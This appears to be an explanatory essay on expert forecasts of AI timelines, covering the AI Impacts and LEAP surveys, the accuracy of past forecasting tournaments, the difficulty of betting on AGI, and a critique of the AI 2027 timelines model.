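Grace and colleagues combined thousands of answers into one forecast by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. Averaging the years themselves would have been useless because a few people typed enormous numbers. The mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000.

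Adamczewski used the same answers but merged the HLMI and FAOL forecasts into one and took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. His curve gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, while the other analysis gives a 50% chance by 2047.

The choice between mean and median matters because the answers are lopsided. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 0%, 0%, 2%, 10% and 80%. Their mean is 18% and their median is 2%. The real FAOL answers for 2040 and 2060 are similarly skewed, with most people near zero and a few very high. For 2080 and 2100 they split into one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so an average is close to hardly anyone's answer. Several centuries out, a minority of doubters still holds the mean down, so the mean curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

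Adamczewski rated his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and his confidence in merging the milestones as "moderate". Merging them stops people from picking whichever wording suits them, but if researchers had different events in mind, the merged forecast of 2073 doesn't apply to either event.

He was much more confident that summaries should show how widely researchers disagree. In his analysis, a quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

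He also found that people quote the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. When a journal later published the 2023 survey, for instance, PYMNTS ran the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. Someone who says experts expect AI much later than the newspapers claim can therefore cite the same experts as the newspapers.

Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. She has a point about the wording, since we know about these effects because AI Impacts asked the question in several ways. A survey with only one version would have produced a single date that seemed much more certain.

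### LEAP and its AGI question

The Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP, the panel behind several of the forecasts above, to collect predictions that it could later check. The panel has more than 300 experts. In late 2025, the institute reported that they included 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, and the institute weights the public's answers to match the American population.

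The panel has answered a new set of questions roughly every month since June 2025, and the institute plans to continue until 2028. Most questions will have a public answer, such as a benchmark score or a share of electricity use. The institute can score those forecasts once the answer is published, and a few can already be checked against what happened. When a question will have no public answer, the institute sometimes asks panelists to predict what the panel itself will say.

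It did this for AGI in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's members will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They also gave the year in which they would expect this, supposing that it happens. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to meet both of these conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
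- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance, with a median year of 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The wording is inconsistent even within the same article. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute defines the milestone as AI that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote doesn't mention costs or the panel's agreement, so a reader who quotes it is describing a different event.

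The 2050 median is also conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100. Without that condition, the chance by any year is only 80% as high, so it reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the experts' 50% for 2050 and their 75% for 2065, so by interpolation the unconditional median is roughly 2057. The same correction moves the 25% point only from 2039 to about 2042, because little of the early probability depends on what happens late in the century.

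This calculation treats the medians as if they came from one person, but they are separate medians across a whole panel. Take three experts:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Median year, if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 2040 |
| Bo | 80% | 2070 |
| Cy | 50% | 2050 |

The median chance is 80% and the median year is 2050, as in LEAP. But Ana's unconditional median is shortly after 2040, Bo's is after 2070, and Cy reaches 50% only in 2100. The middle of these, Bo's, is well over a decade later than 2057. The shortcut would work much better if the experts who were surest of AGI also expected it soonest. This seems likely, but only the individual answers could confirm it. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement between experts, so few real experts may resemble the typical one described by the medians.

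LEAP's date of 2050 is close to the 2047 from the 2023 survey of researchers mostly by coincidence. LEAP's milestone excludes physical work, so it should be easier to reach. Without the condition, LEAP's date is also about 15 years later than the 2042 from AI Impacts' newest round. The panels have different members, and LEAP requires a product to be on the market and a majority to accept that it is AGI. It's hard to say how much of the gap comes from each difference.

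A looser definition of AGI can move the forecast date to the present. According to a Romanian news article, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. To count as AGI in the poll, a system only had to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it wasn't trained on. About 22% of the researchers said that AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but it is unlikely that a fifth of LEAP's experts would say that a system already exists that beats nine out of ten professionals in every office job.

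LEAP's next two waves dealt with other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the results of Wave 9 in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and those of Wave 10 in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked panelists what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. These are predicted shares of the panel, though people usually quote them as probabilities, and the institute first reported them that way too.

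Yarrow Bouchard, an online critic of the survey, spotted the problem and illustrated it with an election forecast. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might put his chance of winning at 80% or 90%, not 55%.

A blogger who writes as titotal then worked through the confusion. It involved three different quantities:

- the chance that progress will be rapid
- the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice
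- the share of panelists who will choose "rapid"

Panelists had to estimate the share. A footnote in the institute's paper described the chance that "rapid" would be the most common choice, but the main text presented the results as the chance of rapid progress itself.

In titotal's example, an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time, but also thinks there is a 20% chance that the panel will call progress rapid when it isn't. Her chance that the panel will choose "rapid" is then:

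0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

She believes the probability is 23% but correctly answers 36%. Even if she thinks the panel is only 10% likely to be wrong in either direction, her answer should be 28%.

The best answer about the share of panelists also depends on the scoring. Suppose she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. If the institute penalises the square of her error, her best answer is the average she expects, which is again 36%. If it penalises the absolute error, her best answer is 20%, the more likely of her two outcomes. LEAP used squared errors, but few people will work out the best answer in the middle of a survey, especially when the scenarios and instructions run to three and a half pages.

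The example can also be run backwards. If r is the share who would choose "rapid" in a rapid world, and s is the share who would choose it otherwise, then an answer of a implies this belief:

b = (a − s) / (r − s)

With titotal's figures, a published answer of 23% implies a belief of 4%. If the panel errs 10% of the time in each direction, the implied belief is 16%, and if the panel never errs, it is 23%. All three estimates assume that people answered the question as written. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it, so we can't work out what the experts believed.

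Bouchard's other main objection was that the scenarios could have pulled answers upwards. The slow scenario, the option with the least progress, already included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Someone who expected AI to stall still had to predict votes for "slow", and a panelist with no firm opinion might have taken "moderate" as the sensible middle. The pull of a number or description that people have just seen is called anchoring.

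Bouchard thought the slow scenario had less than one chance in a thousand of coming true by 2030. A researcher on the LEAP team replied that some people said it had already happened. The scenario's programming part no longer looks outlandish, given the time horizons METR has measured since. But if people disagree this much about what the scenario describes, they can give the same answer while expecting very different things, whether or not Bouchard's forecast was right.

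The LEAP researcher also pointed out that the question asked only for the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He thought the panelists could understand this, which is plausible for experts but less so for 1,400 members of the public. Without a second version of the question, nobody can say whether the scenarios shifted the answers. Bouchard cited a 2023 study by the same institute to show how large such effects can be. People's median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they gave it as a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave it as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. The LEAP researcher answered that this problem was specific to very small probabilities. That is fair, and timelines mostly involve larger ones, but the AI Impacts surveys show that wording can also change forecast dates considerably.

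### Scoring a forecast by what a panel will say

The institute sensibly asked how the panel would vote, because votes can be counted. People may well disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so no one could score a forecast of rapid progress directly. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's researchers, added that the method can separate an expert's stubbornness from his forecast. Even if an expert will call progress rapid whatever happens, it is still useful to have him predict what his colleagues will say, and to reward him if he is right.

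Critics replied that a single number can't do this, because an expert who answers 50% may be unsure about AI or may think that the panel votes more or less at random. Scoring also rewards her for predicting the panel's mistakes. If she thinks the other members are too easily impressed by AI, she should raise her answer even though her own view of AI hasn't changed.

The institute accepted that it had misreported the result and corrected its paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error made little difference to the paper, because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. Titotal agreed that the other results still stood, but noted that few of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general. This one was the closest to a question about whether AI will transform the world soon, so people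 were always likely to quote it on its own.

Wave 8's AGI question is better because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. But it still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about people. An expert who gives AGI an 85% chance, and a 94% chance that a majority would recognise it if it arrived, should answer 80%. The argument from scoring is also weaker here than for 2030. If the institute closes LEAP in 2028 as planned, there will be no panel to ask in 2050.

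### Asking and quoting more carefully

Titotal suggested asking panelists for both their own probability of each scenario and their predictions about the panel. The institute could score the predictions, and readers would learn from the probabilities what the experts believe. The extra question seems worth adding, since people will quote the answers as beliefs anyway.

Surveys should also test important questions in at least two wordings, as AI Impacts does. Sarma and colleagues list framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, and a survey with only one wording can't measure them. The institute says it is running such tests within LEAP. The tests require either a separate group of respondents for each wording or a longer survey, and people answer carelessly when they are tired.

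Anyone who quotes a survey should at least name the event, the year in which people answered and any condition attached to the date. Adamczewski also advises giving two points on the curve instead of the median alone. For example, the LEAP experts' answers in spring 2026 implied about a 25% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2042 that AI can outperform strong professionals at office work, and a 50% chance that they will agree by 2057. Someone planning for the 2040s could use this forecast, though it is longer than "experts expect AGI by 2050".

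## Whose forecasts have been right so far

Nobody can score a forecast for 2057 yet, but many of the people who make such forecasts have also predicted benchmark scores, company revenues and contest results for years that have now passed. Forecasters with short timelines and those with long ones usually cite different parts of this record.

### The 2022 tournament

The most detailed test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on AI, pandemics and other threats. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Williams, who wrote with the institute about the biological questions, gives 89 superforecasters and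 80 experts. Her count is probably right, because she also reports that 89 superforecasters completed a survey before the tournament began.

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred. "Domain experts" are experts answering questions about their own field.

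| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
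| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups expected slower progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions.

Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, which made their AI forecasts more accurate.

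Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports combining forecasts over choosing one. But individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and they didn't beat the trend rule.

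The success of the simple rules gives some support to forecasters who start from base rates. But the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who predicted no change in AI's test scores would have been wrong about every result in the table.

### What one surprise is worth

The domain experts gave the olympiad medal an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so it was about 3.7 times as likely on the experts' forecast. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should now think there is about a 79% chance that the experts are the better guide (odds of 3.7 to 1). Someone who had thought the superforecasters twice as likely to be the better guide should now put that chance at about 65% (1.9 to 1).

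That is a moderate change, and the experts' forecast was still bad. Their 8.6% gives a Brier score of 0.84, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

The four results in the table aren't independent, so it would be wrong to multiply their ratios to get about 65 and conclude that the experts are almost certain to be the better guide. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, so an improvement in the underlying model tends to raise all three scores, and the olympiad draws on some of the same advances.

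Suppose a doubter gives each of two benchmarks a 10% chance of a surprisingly high score, and a believer gives each 25%. If the benchmarks were independent, two surprises would favor the believer by 6.25 to 1 (2.5 × 2.5). But both know that the same models take both tests, so after one surprise, the doubter would put the chance of the other at 60% and the believer would put it at 80%. The doubter therefore gives the pair of surprises a 6% chance (0.1 × 0.6), and the believer gives it 20% (0.25 × 0.8). Together the surprises favor the believer by only 3.3 to 1, because the second multiplies the ratio by 1.3 instead of 2.5.

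If each of the other three results added about that much to the olympiad's 3.7, the four together would favor the experts by 8 or 9 to 1 instead of 65 to 1. Even that ratio may be too high, because the groups were small. As few as five AI experts answered some of the tournament's questions about AGI.

The ratios also measure only who was better at predicting test results. Someone could accept that the experts predicted all four more accurately and still think none of the tests has much to do with AGI.

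A more direct test is due in 2030, when the institute will check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The result will favor the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1, if he doesn't. People with long timelines can be right year after year and gain very little credit, because their opponents also thought AGI probably wouldn't arrive in any given year.

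### Whether superforecasters' skill carries over to AI

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that skill in one field doesn't necessarily transfer to another. It also notes that experts are often poor forecasters in their own field, so evidence that superforecasters forecast AI poorly wouldn't be enough reason to trust AI researchers instead.

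The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and had given little probability to scores as high as the actual ones. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Knowing the subject may have helped the experts understand why the first year had surprised them.

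AI researchers have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a survey that asked 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones, six years before ChatGPT. It opens with the verdict that they got the pace of progress "just right" overall. They did worse in the next round, in mid-2022. They expected that AI would not be able to write a high-school history essay for years, but it could within months.

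Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also answered questions about inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model, including how fast spending on the most expensive training run would grow. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the superforecasters' range as 6.4% to 11% a year and the experts' as 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch AI's was 34% to 91%. At the superforecasters' highest rate, the $35 million they thought the largest run cost in 2022 would grow to about $81 million in 2030. At Epoch's lowest rate, its starting figure of $60 million would grow to about $620 million.

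*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts* reports that the tournament's forecasts of the largest training run by 2024 and of how much computing a dollar would buy soon proved wrong. Cotra's figure was also wrong, but it was bound to end up closer, because the true value already lay outside the tournament's 90% interval.

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 for transformative AI, instead of her original 2050. It also gives about a 35% chance by 2070, while the superforecasters themselves gave 3.75%. Most of their doubt must therefore come from something other than bad inputs, such as distrust of the model or of the idea that computing power is enough.

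The institute also wanted to know whether accuracy in the short run went with particular views about the long run. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero. The best short-run forecasters were on both sides of the long-run dispute, so following them would not have settled it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two sides had not converged through discussion either.

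This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. A forecaster who was excellent on AI but average on other topics, such as hydrogen, would be hard to spot. The risk estimates also depend only partly on timelines.

Larsen's complaint that superforecasters keep underestimating benchmarks is fair for 2022 and 2023. It's less clear that they still underestimate them more than the experts do. In 2026 the superforecasters gave an earlier date than the experts for an eight-hour time horizon, and nobody knows yet which group was closer.

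### The first tests of LEAP

One of LEAP's forecasts soon proved about five years too slow. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists predicted the best score AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed.

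A reader objected that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five of them to score 33%. When LEAP asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than those four models had together.

The objection makes the result less surprising, but still somewhat surprising. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 only about 5% of the time. But LEAP's question counts the best score by any model, and the chance that at least one of several such models would score that high is greater.

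The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon also look low. The record was 1.5 hours when the spring survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. That was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, with almost eight months of the year left.

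A record can only rise, so all three medians will probably be too low. If the 80% record doubled every seven months from May, as the 50% horizon did until 2025, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of December and eight hours in early 2027. This simple extrapolation implies faster progress than either the superforecasters or the experts predicted. Their median dates for eight hours were 2028 and 2030, respectively.

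### The record of people with short timelines

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict AI progress in 2025. Half of the 421 who did expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reports how accurate their predictions for 2025 were.

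| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
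| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Some of the starting values soon went out of date. Within weeks, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, and some people made their predictions after seeing those results.

The benchmark forecasts were good, especially compared with those from the 2022 tournament. The group did less well at predicting OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Its median forecasts gave a 60% chance that the rating would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much.

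The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. The correct total was about $6.4 billion. Many people seem to have doubled or tripled the starting figure, but even tripling the correct one would have given only $19.2 billion. People who expected AI to transform the world within about 15 years still underestimated how much customers would pay for it within a year.

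Ajeya Cotra, who came third, also underestimated revenue, expecting about $17 billion. Unlike the group as a whole, she was somewhat too optimistic about most of the benchmarks. She points out that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating usefulness.

In the same survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. About four in five of the later group still expected it by 2040, so the comparison was mostly between short and very short timelines and offers little support for a median of 2060.

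Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors also graded their own scenario in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated how fast each quantity moved in 2025 compared with the scenario, and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%.

SWE-bench Verified was one of the slower measures. The forecasters had predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation several months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecasters' original model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph they first published, which contained an error.

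The overall grade depends on how they combine these results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%. Without the categories, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They chose the method that gave the lower grade and explained why, though an outside grader would still have been better.

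*AI 2027* places the step from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, that step would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, by the same arithmetic, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. The authors expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so they put the step between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Because they wrote the scenario to show an early arrival, a grade of 65% may not be far below what they expected.

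They also made many qualitative predictions, and judged most of these to be on pace. For example, they had written that AI agents for personal errands would struggle to find many users while specialised coding agents changed programmers' work. Their short-timeline forecast therefore included slow adoption by the public. But they had expected the leading AI company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now think the lead was two months at most.

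A harder test comes at the end of 2026, when the central run of *AI 2027*'s original model puts the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks, or roughly 120 hours. The seven-month trend from May gives 6.7 hours, about one-eighteenth as long. A single METR measurement could therefore show that LEAP's experts were too cautious and that *AI 2027* was much too fast. METR may be unable to provide it, though. Cotra says that measuring even a 24-hour horizon accurately would require new tasks.

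The AI Futures authors' timelines lengthened during 2025, and sceptics can fairly cite this as a retreat. But other median forecasts have moved much further in the opposite direction. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* reports that expert medians for AGI went from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years, and gives 2033 as the Metaculus median in February 2026. Neither change tests anyone's accuracy, because a moving median shows only that forecasters changed their minds, which they can do for bad reasons.

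### Why bets settle so little

Some forecasters have tried to settle their disagreement by giving probabilities for the same event. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who expected steadier progress in AI, gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, who expected sudden leaps, gave at least 16%.

The medal favors Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1, a smaller margin than that between the tournament's experts and superforecasters. The result is only weak evidence about whether progress is sudden, because someone who expects steady progress can still misjudge how hard the olympiad is. All the models also failed the sixth problem, which is typically the hardest.

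Bets on transformative AI itself are hard to make fair. A commenter on Cotra's forecasts for 2026 offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but asked whether any terms would suit both sides, given that one could invest the money instead and the other could take out a loan.

If AI kills everyone, or makes everyone rich, a person who bet on it gains little from being paid afterwards. The sceptic therefore has to pay first, and the believer repays a larger sum if the date passes without transformative AI. Suppose the sceptic hands over $1,000 now for repayment in four years. He could have invested it at 7% a year and had $1,311. If he thinks there is a 5% chance of transformative AI in that time, the believer has to promise him at least $1,380 (1,311/0.95) for him to do as well on average.

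The believer can borrow $1,000 from a bank at 8% and owe $1,360 after four years. If she thinks the arrival of AI would make debts meaningless, she won't expect to repay the bank in that case either. She should therefore refuse to promise the sceptic more than $1,360, and no terms suit both of them. This is true whether she gives AI a 20% or a 90% chance of arriving.

The bet is better for her than a bank loan only if she expects money to keep its value. She would then have to repay the bank whether or not AI arrived, but would owe the sceptic only if it didn't. If she gives AI a 60% chance, a promise of $1,380 costs her $552 on average, much less than the loan would. Refusing to bet is therefore poor evidence that someone doesn't believe her own timeline, especially if she expects a catastrophe.

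The two sides also have to agree on what would make a forecast correct. One of Cotra's easier predictions for 2026 was that AI would match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or a game about as hard. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps. People could disagree about whether a child plays better than that, and they could disagree far more about what counts as "transformative" AI.

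Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a clearer test of one company's forecast. Anthropic's prediction will be clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of several kinds of work, including nearly all AI research. The author expects the prediction to fail. Employees of AI companies should be able to judge this quickly, but outsiders may have to wait if the companies keep their best models to themselves.

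### Benchmarks or economic effects

People with short timelines read this record as a series of underestimates. Superforecasters, experts and LEAP's panel all set their benchmark forecasts too low, and even the enthusiasts who answered AI Digest's survey underestimated revenue. People with long timelines reply that benchmarks are the wrong test, because AI can do very well on them without changing the economy much.

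*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), an older analysis of 69 questions about AI that Metaculus users had answered, gives that reply some support. The users underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, but the difference was small enough that it could have been chance. Across all the questions, they showed no bias towards fast or slow progress.

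Prieto doubted that some of these measures had much to do with AI. The computing questions were mostly about supercomputers that scientists use for simulations, and most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Someone could accept every number in his analysis and still think they are weak evidence about the years since.

Forecasters can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Lifland and Erdil have very different timelines, and Epoch AI says a crucial reason is that Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to progress towards AGI. Both could correctly predict every benchmark score next year and still have timelines that are decades apart.

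Revenue is harder for people with long timelines to dismiss than test scores, since customers usually pay for AI because they find it useful. The three companies' combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, faster than either camp seems to have expected. One of the *AI 2027* authors said on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead of their prediction. But $30 billion is a tiny part of the world economy, and what customers spend on AI doesn't show how much more they produce with it. The Danish study, for example, found almost no effect on the labor market.

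The right test depends on what a person is forecasting. Slow adoption by firms is evidence against forecasts of rapid economic change, but the AI Futures milestones depend more on whether AI speeds up research inside AI companies.

On that measure, progress at the end of 2025 was behind the schedule in *AI 2027*. Its authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, so their figure for the end of the year was close to their original figure for the scenario's start. The evidence was thin. METR's trial had found that programmers worked more slowly with AI tools from early 2025, while Anthropic's technical staff later reported that AI doubled their coding output. Even if output did double, research as a whole would speed up by much less, because researchers also have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

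This was the most serious gap in the record of people with short timelines, because the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. METR's November 2026 finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is therefore better evidence for their view than another high benchmark score would be, although outsiders can't check most of it.

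## The public dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

Results can show that a forecast was wrong, but they rarely show which step of the reasoning failed. To find that step, someone has to examine the model itself. Outsiders could do this with *AI 2027* because it published the method and code behind its timelines along with the story.

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, had planned to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, and one video about it drew millions of views. In June 2025 he published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), which argued that the timelines model was poor even for someone who shared its authors' outlook. Eli Lifland, one of the model's two main forecasters, checked a draft for errors and replied the same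 day. He and Daniel Kokotajlo gave a much longer answer that December in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

### How the model worked

The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The authors used two methods. The simpler one extended METR's trend in time horizons, and it needed four main inputs:

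- **A starting horizon.** The authors used 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of the best public model in early 2025.
- **A doubling time.** Their central value was 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months.
- **A threshold.** Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of human work. His fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.
- **A speed-up.** As AI improved, it would help with AI research, so each calendar month would bring more progress.

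The model drew most of these values at random from their ranges and ran many times to produce a spread of dates. It also added some months for the first superhuman coder to become cheap and fast.

Getting from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold takes about 10 doublings, and getting to Lifland's takes about 16, assuming about 167 working hours in a month. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, they would take 45 and 73 months respectively. Lifland gave this steady growth a 45% chance, before counting AI's help with research. He gave another 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth that slows down.

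The formula for the superexponential curve follows from adding up the doublings. Let the first take T₀ months, and let each one after that take a fraction α less time. The time for n doublings is then:

t = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + … + T₀(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ = T₀[1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

Solving for n gives the number of doublings by time t, and so the horizon, starting from H₀:

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

H = H₀ · 2ⁿ

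As t approaches T₀/α, n grows without limit and the horizon becomes infinite. With T₀ at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, this happens after 45 months, around the start of 2029. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

The starting horizon doesn't appear in T₀/α, so it doesn't affect when the curve becomes infinite. The table shows how many months each curve takes to reach the two thresholds, assuming AI doesn't help speed up research.

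| Starting horizon | Growth | Months to 1.5-month threshold | Months to 10-year threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Steady | 45 | 73 |
| 15 minutes | Superexponential | 29 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | Steady | 206 | 234 |
| 15 nanoseconds | Superexponential | 45 | 45 |

A Reddit user ran the AI 2027 timelines model with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, because the model also gave weight to slower curves, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

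### The shape of the curve

Titotal's most serious objection was that the authors had no good reason to choose this particular curve. "Superexponential" only means faster than exponential, and countless curves fit that description without reaching infinity in a finite time.

One argument in the AI 2027 write-up was that AI companies now release models sooner after training them. Titotal replied that if early models waited seven months for release and recent ones wait only one, the real gaps between models were longer than the release dates suggest, so progress has been slower than it looks. Lifland agreed and withdrew the argument. The write-up also cited METR's finding that horizons doubled every three and a half months in 2024–25, compared with every seven months over the longer period. Titotal answered that this could be a temporary burst, or a move to a faster but steady rate.

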